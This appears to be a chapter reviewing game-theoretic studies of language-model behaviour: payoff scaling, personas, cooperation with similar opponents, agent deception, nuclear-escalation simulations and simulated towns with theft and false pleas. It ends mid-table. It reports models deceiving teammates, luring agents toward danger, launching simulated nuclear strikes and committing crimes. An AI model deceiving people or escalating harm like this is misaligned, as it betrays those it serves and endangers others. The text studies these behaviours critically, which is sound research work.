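Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, λ, makes no difference to what a player should do. If one option is worth 6 points and another 4, the first is still better when they are worth 60 and 40. The threshold for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma stays the same too, because λ cancels:

*(5λ − 3λ) / (5λ − λ) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2*

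If a model plays differently after such a change, neither the structure of the game nor kindness like Anna's can be the reason. She counts each of Ben's points as half of one of her own, so multiplying all the points by ten makes option X worth 160 to her and Y worth 95, and she still takes X. But a motive of fixed size could explain the change. A player who would give up up to three points to avoid betraying a partner will cooperate when betrayal gains two points and defect when it gains 20. A model might also misread the numbers, or associate large ones with a different kind of situation.

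Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied the numbers in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 40 games per setting, in English and Vietnamese. The numbers appear in the paper as payoffs in one place and penalties in another. Only penalties fit the options labelled cooperation and defection, so the table gives the player's penalty.

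| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Player defects | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, while Mistral Large defected more when they were large, as a player with a motive of fixed size would. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern, and in Vietnamese, with the smallest penalties, it seems to have tried to maximize its penalty points. A cooperative player who made that mistake would choose the option that counts as defection, because it gives both players six points instead of two, and an observer could mistake the misreading for selfishness.

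One caption in the study swaps the labels for high and low stakes, so the direction of these effects is a little uncertain. The language of the prompt also mattered, although, like λ, it has nothing to do with the incentives. Models with lower penalties in English tended to have higher ones in Vietnamese.

The same three models responded much more consistently when the incentives really changed. In a second game, each of three players could keep ten points or contribute them to a pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally among the players. Each contributor got back a third of their own multiplied contribution, so contributing lowered that player's score by 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points. All three models contributed more as this reduction shrank, in both languages.

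### Four players and a climate policy

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) varied whether the model received a persona (a short description of who it was and what it wanted) and whether it saw the payoffs. It used a factorial design, meaning it tested every combination of these two factors.

Four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chooses once between a green option and a selfish one, without seeing the others' choices. The industrialist can produce cleanly or pollute, the government can regulate or do nothing, the activist can campaign or save its resources, and the citizen can buy green products or cheap ones.

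In 41 of the 53 scenarios, everyone choosing the green option is an equilibrium, meaning no player would gain by switching alone, while everyone choosing the selfish option is not. In the other 12, the reverse is true. In one of those, a debt crisis, the industrialist earns between 9.5 and 15 points by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, including two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model played every scenario five times per condition, so it had 60 runs per condition in the 12 selfish scenarios. The table shows how many of those 60 runs ended in equilibrium.

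| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Qwen-7B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad summarize the last column differently, reporting that 88.6% of Qwen-32B's equilibria in that condition were selfish, against 39.6% of Qwen-7B's. Their own counts don't support these figures. Across all 53 scenarios, Qwen-32B reached 88 equilibria, 54 of them (61%) in selfish scenarios, and Qwen-7B reached 147, 39 of them (27%) in selfish scenarios. The 39.6% is the share for the two models combined. Some of the study's tables also show no runs in which everyone chose the selfish option, so a few of the 54 and 39 may have been other equilibria. The jump from zero to 54 in 60 is still far too large to be chance.

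It is less clear that the persona caused it. The prompt without a persona described the model as "a player in a strategic game" that should choose "based on the payoff information provided." Removing the persona therefore also gave the model a new goal. This may be why removing it had no effect when the payoffs were hidden and the model had no such information to use. One of the study's seven versions of the persona prompt kept the character but made maximizing the payoff the primary objective. Comparing that version with the prompt without a persona would show what the character adds. The persona's wording evidently matters, because the average scenario produced more than two kinds of outcome across the seven versions.

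A model could get zero because a single role, such as the activist, always refused the selfish option. All four players have to choose correctly to reach these equilibria, so even if each did so 90% of the time, only 0.9⁴ = 66% of runs would succeed. When the models had personas and saw the payoffs, none of the 240 runs in selfish scenarios ended with everyone choosing green either, so the players must have split. In one printed example, a Qwen-7B industrialist with a persona compared the payoffs and polluted.

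Removing the persona didn't simply make the models follow incentives, either. In the green scenarios without a persona, Qwen-32B reached equilibrium in 96.1% of runs when the payoffs were hidden, but in only 16.6% when they were shown. Llama-8B's rate fell only from 97.6% to 93.2%. A player that followed the payoffs correctly should have done well in both kinds of scenario. Some of the change may have come from confusion, since these small models had to read a table of 16 outcomes with four payoffs each.

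### An opponent who thinks like you

The third experiment changed what models were told about their opponents. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator nothing. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points and stated how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%.

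Suppose a model takes 60% similarity to mean a 60% chance that the opponent will make the same choice, and assumes that the opponent otherwise defects. With similarity *s*, its expected points are:

- Cooperate: *2s + 0(1 − s) = 2s*
- Defect: *1s + 1(1 − s) = 1*

Cooperation is better when *s* is above one-half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. *Evidential decision theory* accepts it, because a player's choice is evidence of what a similar player will choose. *Causal decision theory* rejects it, because the player's choice doesn't affect the opponent's choice, and defecting earns one point more either way.

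Without a similarity figure, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. When given a figure, six of the nine models cooperated more as similarity rose, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose almost at random throughout.

Kundu and colleagues then changed the payoffs for five of the models. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4.

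| Payoffs | Similarity at which cooperation should begin to pay | Similarity at which the models cooperated almost fully |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 60–80% |
| All multiplied by 3 or 10 | 50% | About the same |
| 3 or 7 extra points when the opponent cooperates | 20% or about 10% | 10–30% |

These models responded only to the change that should matter, at least by evidential reasoning. With three extra points, mutual cooperation earns 5, so cooperating is worth *5s* and beats a guaranteed 1 point when *s* is above 20%. By causal reasoning, the extra points make no difference, since defecting still earns exactly one point more. So whether the new payoffs give a player a reason to cooperate depends on how it reasons about similar opponents. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting under the new payoffs.

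That way of reasoning may itself be a disposition, but it isn't kindness. A language model classified most of the players' written reasons as concern for their own gain, and very few as concern for the players' total points. An observer who saw only the moves might call Gemini generous and GPT-5.4 mini selfish, although both were trying to get as many points as possible. The tendency carried over only partly to a three-player public goods game, where Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%, while DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

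The researchers also changed the wording but not the information, telling models, for example, that the opponent was 20% different instead of 80% similar. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini played much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. But Claude now always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Each condition had ten samples, so small differences like DeepSeek's mean little, but the changes in Claude and Gemma were large.

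Some models seemed to react to the mere idea of similarity. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher similarity scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that the similarity score was unavailable. Expected points can't explain these choices, so although Gemini responded sensibly to the payoffs, they don't fully account for its behavior.

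### Deception among agents with the same goal

All three experiments so far gave the models a recognizable game. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, removed the usual cues. Agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources for a settlement and could send one another any messages they liked. The prompts presented their goals as a story and didn't mention strategy or deception. Some groups shared a goal, some competed, and some were mixed.

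| | Shared goal | Competing goals | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were deceptive | 28.65% | 21.65% | 19.31% |

Judging by the incentives, we would expect the opposite order. An agent may gain something by misleading a competitor, but misleading a teammate about where to find food makes their common goal harder to reach. The prompts neither requested nor permitted deception, so the agents weren't following an instruction to lie either.

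The definition of deception therefore matters. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis on the same experiment, checks messages against a log of the agents' discoveries, which it treats as the truth, and distinguishes invented claims, omissions and partial reports. A language model then judges whether the agent had planned the deception. A false message can fail the check against the log without any intent to mislead, for instance if the agent misremembers what it found or guesses.

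Error would explain the figures for agents with a shared goal quite well. Only about 19% of their deceptive rounds were premeditated, compared with about 80% for competing agents. Invented claims were also two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones, as the settlement ran out of resources. The thesis concludes that deception was more closely tied to scarcity than to the agents' goals. Scarcity could tempt a teammate to exaggerate, but it could also coincide with longer histories that are harder to keep track of.

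The competing agents were probably less honest than their rate of deceptive messages suggests, because they often hoarded resources and said nothing. In 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds, they planned to withhold information and sent no deceptive messages. The incentive to compete may therefore have changed the form of deception from false statements to silence, and counting only false statements would make this look like an improvement.

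A test's format can also affect whether deception looks planned. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine models played one-shot games in which researchers assigned their public announcements of what they would do. The models broke these announcements in about 57% of scenarios, and most models' written reasoning showed no awareness of doing so. They may not have thought of the announcements as promises, since they hadn't chosen them. The models in *When Agents Lie* planned many of their false announcements, but they had to write a private plan first, which may encourage planning. The two studies also used different models and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

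Even a planned false announcement need not hurt anyone. In one game in *When Agents Lie*, five diners split the bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal that the others will help pay for. Copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. They all earned nearly the most they could have earned together. Judged by deception rate alone, they look similar to copies of GPT-5.2, which broke 96.7% of their announcements and all ordered expensive meals.

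Models can deceive without being prompted to, and mentioning deception in the prompt can make them deceive more. In a bidding game in *Evolving Deception* (2026), models deceived in most cases when the prompt didn't mention deception. When GPT-5 was explicitly permitted to deceive, a measure of how heavily it relied on fabrication rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but this didn't help it win.

Shi and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4, so their experiment can't show whether another model would have misled its teammates. *Four Bridges* (2026) compares many models under one set of rules, in a game where only one agent knows which room is deadly. Depending on the model, that agent deceived the others in 6% to 100% of runs. Rates also varied widely among models from the same company, from 6% to 90% for GPT models and from 59% to 100% for Claude models. Models also deceived in different ways. Claude Opus 5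 lured another agent toward the deadly room in 90% of its runs, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or endorsed a plan that put someone there.

The informed agent ended up alone in a room with food in 91% of runs, and this rate varied little between honest and deceptive behavior. If that was its goal, deception gained it very little, and the game's rules don't explain why some models deceived so much more than others. But a model may not have predicted that honesty would work about as well as deception, so differences in beliefs remain a possible explanation alongside differences in values.

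### Which changes mattered

Sorting the changes by what they do to the incentives shows where the rules stop explaining the results.

| Change | Does it change the incentives? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all payoffs | No | GPT-4o and Mistral Large changed in opposite directions, but the newer models hardly changed |
| Make cooperation more valuable or cheaper | Yes | Most models cooperated more |
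| Say "different" instead of "similar" | No | Claude and Gemma changed greatly, Gemini hardly at all |
| Replace the persona with an instruction to follow the payoffs | Yes, because the goal changes | Large change for Qwen when it saw the payoffs, little for Llama |
| Give agents competing goals | Yes | Fewer deceptive messages but more planned silence |

The second row is evidence that incentives drive much of what models do, and the rows marked "No" are evidence that incentives don't account for all of it. But sensitivity to wording isn't good evidence of character. If Claude cooperates with a player described as 80% similar and defects against one described as 20% different, neither choice shows a settled attitude toward such players. The stable tendency, if there is one, is the sensitivity to wording. Making the same choice under every wording is better evidence of character, provided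 the model has understood the game.

The effects also differ between models, so one model's result may not hold for another. The older models' response to larger numbers may have been a weakness that later training removed. But Kundu and colleagues used a single game instead of ten rounds, and no one has run the exact older test on the newer models.

### Is a persona part of the disposition?

In the persona experiment, when a model playing an activist refuses to act selfishly, it is unclear whether the refusal should count as the model's own *disposition* or as a response to its situation.

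The main reason to treat the persona as part of the situation is that someone else writes it and can replace it in seconds. Qwen-32B produced no selfish equilibria with one prompt and 54 with another. A persona often contains a goal as well. The industrialist's includes the line "You prefer profitability and flexibility," which works much like the order to conquer the map in the Diplomacy prompts. Judging the model by its behavior in that role would repeat the mistake of Jones and Harris's readers, who took an assigned essay as evidence of the writer's views.

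A model always plays in some role. Developers train chatbots to behave as helpful assistants, and that character is present even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The prompt "You are a player in a strategic game" also assigns a role, one that invites ruthless play. Removing a persona therefore doesn't reveal a truer model. If a company sells an assistant with a fixed persona, that persona persists across tasks, as the definition of a disposition requires. A customer who wants to know whether the assistant will deceive a supplier learns little from how the same model behaves without the persona.

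A persona is part of the situation when an evaluator is testing the underlying model, but part of the disposition when the test is of a finished product whose persona doesn't change. Evaluators should say which of the two they are testing, and should give every model the same persona when comparing underlying models.

Even then, how a model responds to a persona is a property of the model. One model might completely follow an order to be selfish, while another keeps some concern for its partners. Each response would be a conditional disposition, like the if-then profiles of the children at summer camp. Huynh and colleagues looked for such differences in their public goods game. Under a selfish persona, Claude 3.5 Haiku still contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral Large about 1% and GPT-4o never. They attribute Claude's remaining contributions to its training, but with at most ten games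 per condition, gaps of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

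## Nuclear escalation when defeat has a deadline

In one widely reported experiment, a deadline seemed to turn a restrained model into a ruthless one, though it changed only how much time the player had left. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Kenneth Payne is a professor of strategy at King's College London and co-wrote the 2025 study of strategic fingerprints.

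### How a player wins

One state, Alpha, has more and better nuclear weapons, while the other, Beta, has the larger army. On each turn, both models assess the crisis and predict the opponent's next move. Each then announces what it intends to do and separately chooses what it will do, which needn't match the announcement. Neither model sees the other's announcement or action until the turn is over.

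The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions. They see a description of each action but not its number.

| Value | Actions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures | 8 |
| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions | 1 |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion, threats against forces | 4 |
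| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 1 |
| 575 to 950 | Wider strikes (575, 725), a threat to cities (850), a final warning (950) | 4 |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war | 1 |

The side that chooses the higher action gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two actions is larger. A player wins when the balance reaches five points in its favor. If time runs out first, the player with more territory wins. A player can also surrender, and if both choose all-out war on the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction. Until someone has used a nuclear weapon, the threats at 850 and 950 count only as 350, so a player who wants those threats to have their full effect has a reason to want one used. Fighting weakens both armies, but players lose no points for deaths, and the game has no peace settlement.

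These rules reward escalation, so it isn't surprising that 95% of the games reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use. That figure counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, so the share of games in which a player fired a nuclear weapon may be a little lower.

### The deadline effect

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve each had a limit of 12, 15 or 20 turns. The wins in the table exclude mirror matches, and Claude's peaks are approximate.

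| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Median peak action without a deadline | 175 | 850 | – |
| Median peak action with a deadline | 900 | 850 | – |
| Average action without a deadline | 78 | 187 | 183 |
| Average action with a deadline | 200 | 198 | 180 |

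GPT-5.2 played differently when the games had a deadline. It never went above 450 without a deadline and always reached at least 450 with one, a split that would almost never occur by chance. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough.

The win rates are less reliable. If the deadline made no difference, GPT-5.2's results would still favor games with a deadline at least this strongly about 3% of the time by chance. It also faced a weaker mix of opponents in those games. Five of the eight were against Gemini, the weakest player overall, while three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest. In the fairer comparison, against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one.

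Those three defeats also account for most of the fall in Claude's win rate from 100% to 33%. Against Gemini, Claude won all three games without a deadline and two of three with one. Its own actions hardly changed, so its record got worse mainly because GPT-5.2 began to fight back. Someone who saw only the win rates might think deadlines had affected both models equally.

### Why a losing player waits and then gambles

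Suppose a player is behind and cares only about winning. Each turn of ordinary play gives it a 5% chance of recovering and going on to win. A nuclear strike would win the game 30% of the time and lose it otherwise. (These numbers are invented.) With *n* turns left, the player's chance of winning is:

- *1 − 0.95ⁿ* if it relies on ordinary play
- *1 − 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹* if it plays normally and strikes only on the last turn

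| Turns left | Strike now | Ordinary play only | Ordinary play, then a last-turn strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 40% | 56% |
| 5 | 30% | 23% | 43% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30% |

The best plan is to hold back until the last turn and then strike. The player loses nothing by waiting, since it may recover without a strike and can still gamble on one at the end. A last-turn strike also leaves the opponent no time to retaliate. A player that dislikes nuclear war has even more reason to wait, but on the last turn its only alternative to striking is almost certain defeat. An observer would see a peaceful player suddenly turn violent, even though its preferences had not changed.

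GPT-5.2 reasoned this way on the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, writing that "there is no future turn to recover." It launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon, though he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The rules would lead many players to act late without any such plan. GPT-5.2 also announced the level of attack it chose on the turn it launched the campaign, although Gemini could not see the announcement in time.

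The last turn can't fully explain the escalation, because half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the games without deadlines. A player whose opponent is about to reach five points is running out of time whatever the turn limit, so GPT-5.2 had reason to gamble in those games too, but it held back and lost all four.

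That restraint went against the incentives, so it is better evidence of a disposition than the later attacks. GPT-5.2's stated aims in one such game included "keeping nuclear risks contained." But it also tended to predict milder moves than its opponents made, so it may have underestimated how close it was to losing. Payne suggests that training in which human raters reward harmless answers produced this restraint, and that a deadline can overcome it. He acknowledges that he can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

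Claude did gamble at the end of a game without a deadline. In the only game between different models to last all 40 turns, it announced a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) but threatened GPT-5.2's cities (850). Claude won that game, though it described its position as "catastrophic".

A rival's approaching victory can act as a deadline in other games too. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an AI agent playing the strategy game Civilization VI, which players can win by several routes, including culture, science and diplomacy. The agent was close to a diplomatic victory when it noticed that France was about to win through culture. When its peaceful countermeasures failed, it built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won by a different route.

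This is an anecdote about one game, and nobody replayed it without the French threat. The emergency was also partly the agent's own doing, because it learned about the world only by requesting specific information and didn't notice France's influence until it had been spreading for about a hundred turns. A more attentive player with the same values might never have needed the bombs.

### Claude's ceiling and GPT-5.2's accidents

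Claude never chose all-out war, with or without a deadline. It often stopped at threatening cities, which it said showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons." Payne calls this limit a bright line. The game's rules alone don't explain it, because all-out war gains the most territory unless the opponent chooses it too, and Claude lost four games without trying it.

But the ceiling doesn't distinguish Claude from the other models. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war either, and Gemini did so only once. Each model played 14 games, counting a mirror match as two, so the difference between none and one could easily be chance. Avoiding all-out war looks more like a tendency the three models share.

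GPT-5.2's record includes two all-out wars because of the simulation's accident rule. Any action at 125 or above has a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000. Counting the actions it chose, rather than the accidental results, would lower its median peak with a deadline from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175.

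The accidents matter more for its win rate. Both came on the last turn of games that GPT-5.2 won, so without them it might have won only four games out of eight instead of six. A split at least as uneven as four wins in eight games and none in four would occur by chance about one time in seven.

Accidents also led the models to make the same mistake as people who infer a writer's character from an assigned essay. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, and no model ever told its opponent. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias."

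### Does the restraint carry over?

A much simpler experiment gives all-out attack an even clearer advantage. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. The opponent has no nuclear weapons, so a launch guarantees victory without retaliation. Touchent varied how much of a disputed resource each side held. The table shows how often some of the models launched in 30 runs per position, with the prompt in English.

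| Model | Losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% each | Winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

The last column is the most informative about disposition because the country will win whether or not it launches, so launching barely changes the payoff. GPT-5.2 always launched and Opus 4.6 never did. GPT-5.2 was reluctant to take the final step in Payne's games, but evidently not in this one. It may have launched to remove any remaining doubt about the result rather than to destroy the opponent. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game, included the leaders' expectation of victory, and never mentioned civilians.

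Claude's ceiling didn't fully carry over either. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 launched in at least 90% of runs when launching was the only way to win. Both are newer than the Claude model in Payne's games, so training may account for some of the difference. But Sonnet 4.6's restraint also depended on language. With a Japanese prompt, its launch rate fell from 93% to 17% in the level position and from 40% to zero when it was winning. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate when it was winning from 40% to 93%. Changes this large mean that Sonnet 4.6 has no fixed rule against launching.

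Models seldom choose nuclear attack when there is no game to win. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 written crises and asked what a named country should do, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 was one of the eight, so its willingness to launch in Touchent's game seems to depend heavily on the instruction to win or on the guarantee that nobody can strike back.

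### Why nobody conceded

None of the about 650 choices the models made in Payne's simulation was a concession. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne wrote that losing models "escalated or died trying." He considers two explanations: training may have made giving in unusually hard for the models, or they may have believed that any concession would ruin their reputation.

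The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Suppose Alpha launches a full conventional assault, worth 80.

| Beta's choice | Gap in Alpha's favor |
|---|---|
| Matches the assault (80) | 0 |
| Returns to the start line (0) | 80 |
| Makes a symbolic concession (−5) | 85 |
| Pulls back from advanced positions (−53) | 133 |

A concession always loses more territory than returning to the start line, and the player gets nothing in exchange under the rules. If both sides make the same concession, the balance stays the same, as it would if both returned to the start line. A concession might persuade an opponent to relax, but the opponent would still need territory to win. Several scenarios also state that backing down will lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. A player who wants to win therefore has almost no reason to concede, whatever its attitude to compromise.

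All three models avoided concessions in every game, so consensus in Kelley's sense was complete, which also suggests that the rules explain the behavior. But the models may still have been somewhat reluctant to concede. They returned to the start line 45 times, when a symbolic concession would usually have lost them only slightly more territory. GPT-5.2 also often chose milder actions than its opponent, although it lost territory that way too. Since the models couldn't see the numbers, they may have been reacting to the word "concession."

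A fair test must make conceding worthwhile at least some of the time. For example, a settlement could give each side part of the disputed territory, while continued war reduced the value of all of it. If a model still refused when a settlement was clearly its best option, that would be evidence of a trait. The models in Welfare Diplomacy disarmed when the rules rewarded them for it.

### Was it the deadline or the story?

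Payne used different crises for the games with a deadline and the games without one. The games without a deadline were about an alliance under strain or a rising power challenging a declining one. The games with a deadline were about scarce minerals, an expected nuclear attack, a threatened overthrow of the government, and a military standoff. Some of the deadline scenarios are worded in ways that come close to recommending nuclear weapons. In the scenario about an expected attack, success "requires decisive nuclear action," and in the one about an overthrow, "all options must be considered."

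Payne acknowledges the problem but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the likelier cause. The mineral contest supports this argument because its text contains no mention of nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in one of these games and 725 in the other, and won both. Payne also reports that in earlier runs, where the deadlines were not enforced, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the expected-attack scenario even though it was told that survival depended on striking first. In a mineral contest that continued to turn 40, it was still trying to avoid nuclear war. These runs come closest to the missing comparison, but Payne doesn't say how many there were or exactly what the models were told about the time limit.

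Jensen and colleagues' benchmark also suggests that frightening language alone is not enough to cause nuclear escalation. When they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of GPT-5.2's answers that recommended nuclear threats or use rose by only 4.2 percentage points. The effect could still be larger in Payne's scenarios, because playing a long game is very different from answering one question.

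GPT-5.2 may have changed its play because it was given an explicit goal, and not only because time was short. Payne assumed that the models would try to protect their state, but he notes that the code did not make this explicit. The mineral contest, by contrast, specified that whoever controlled more territory on turn 15 would take everything.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives instead of a model's disposition. But they ran each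 version only a few times, and their players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's simulation mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026) instead point to the models' training data in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and few authors explain how to accept defeat. Training on this material could make every model readily threaten nuclear use. But GPT-5.2 had the same training in all its games, so training data alone can't explain why it escalated mainly in games with deadlines.

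Payne had anticipated a related objection, that his Cold War setting might have prompted the models to act out what they had read. He replied that each model had played both countries and kept its own style, and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. This is good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence that the setting didn't cause the high overall level of escalation, since it could have pushed all three toward escalation and still left differences between them.

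RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that in other simulations, nuclear use usually remained limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Payne's rules allow few such endings because the player with more territory wins when time runs out.

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list. Adding a deadline to some runs would separate its effect from that of the goal. Repetition matters because, in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, five runs of the same crisis prompt all produced the same answer only 43% of the time.

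## Simulated towns and businesses: different models under the same rules

GPT-5.2 played Payne's games differently when the deadline and the scenario changed. Two companies have instead compared different models under the same rules, over much longer runs, one in simulated towns and the other in simulated businesses.

### Five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns that the company Emergence AI ran for up to 15 days. Each had ten agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all the agents in one town, Grok 4.1 Fast in another, Gemini 3 Flash in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth town mixed the four models. All five had the same map, tools and characters, including a scientist, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist.

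Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on grants. It could also ask for gifts, or steal up to ten credits from a nearby agent. Theft, assault and arson were illegal but possible. The agents could pass laws, punish offenders, or remove them if 70% voted in favor.

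The table combines survival figures from the paper with crime counts from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | Agents voted on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favor |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | All died in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All died within seven days without casting a vote |
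| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Agents voted more than in any other town and often disagreed |

Fortune (2026) presented the experiment as a way to see "what kind of world each one builds." The rules alone can't explain the contrast between Claude's town and Gemini's, but they did encourage crime. Agents had to maintain their influence as well as their energy. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do this, but it also labeled physical violence criminal. The conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations." So the models may have differed partly in which of these conflicting instructions they followed.

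Arson is better evidence of a model's disposition than theft, because it brought the arsonist no credits and wasn't on the list of ways to gain influence. GPT-5-mini's low count of two crimes is poor evidence of a peaceful disposition, because its agents did so little that they failed to keep themselves alive. The models also differed in size. Claude Sonnet is mid-sized, while the others were small, cheap versions.

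Claude's town was orderly, but its agents were not always honest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims of poverty against credit records and found 18 false claims in Claude's town, more than in any other. In a typical message, the sender claimed to have no credits and said it would shut down without help. But one false plea sent to five agents counted five times. The 18 claims, together with 11 messages from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims, came from only about six episodes. Claude's agents also had 15 days to send such messages, while Grok's had four.

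### Why ten agents are not ten trials

The same problem affects the crime counts, because agents in one town react to one another. Suppose two models have identical dispositions. Each agent has a 5% chance of stealing unprovoked during the run, and once anyone steals, everyone in that town does. A town of ten agents then has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of having no thefts.

If each model gets one town, there is a 48% chance that one town ends up with ten thieves and the other with none, even though the models are identical. An observer who treated the 20 agents as independent trials would calculate that chance produces such a split about once in 92,000 times, and would wrongly conclude that the models were very different.

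Statisticians allow for this with a formula for the effective number of trials, where *n* is the number of agents in a town and *r* is how strongly their conduct is correlated:

*effective trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Ten agents count as ten trials if *r* is 0, as 1.8 if it is 0.5, and as one if it is 1.

Conflict spread quickly in Grok's town. On the first day, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules.

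Repeating the whole town simulation helps show whether a difference between models is due to chance. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the general outcome was the same each time, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But it published detailed results for only one run of each and didn't give the number of runs, which affects how easily chance could produce the same pattern. If Claude and Grok had three towns each, and all of one model's towns collapsed while all of the other's survived, chance would produce that split one time in ten. With five towns each, it would do so one time in 126.

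### The mixed town

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
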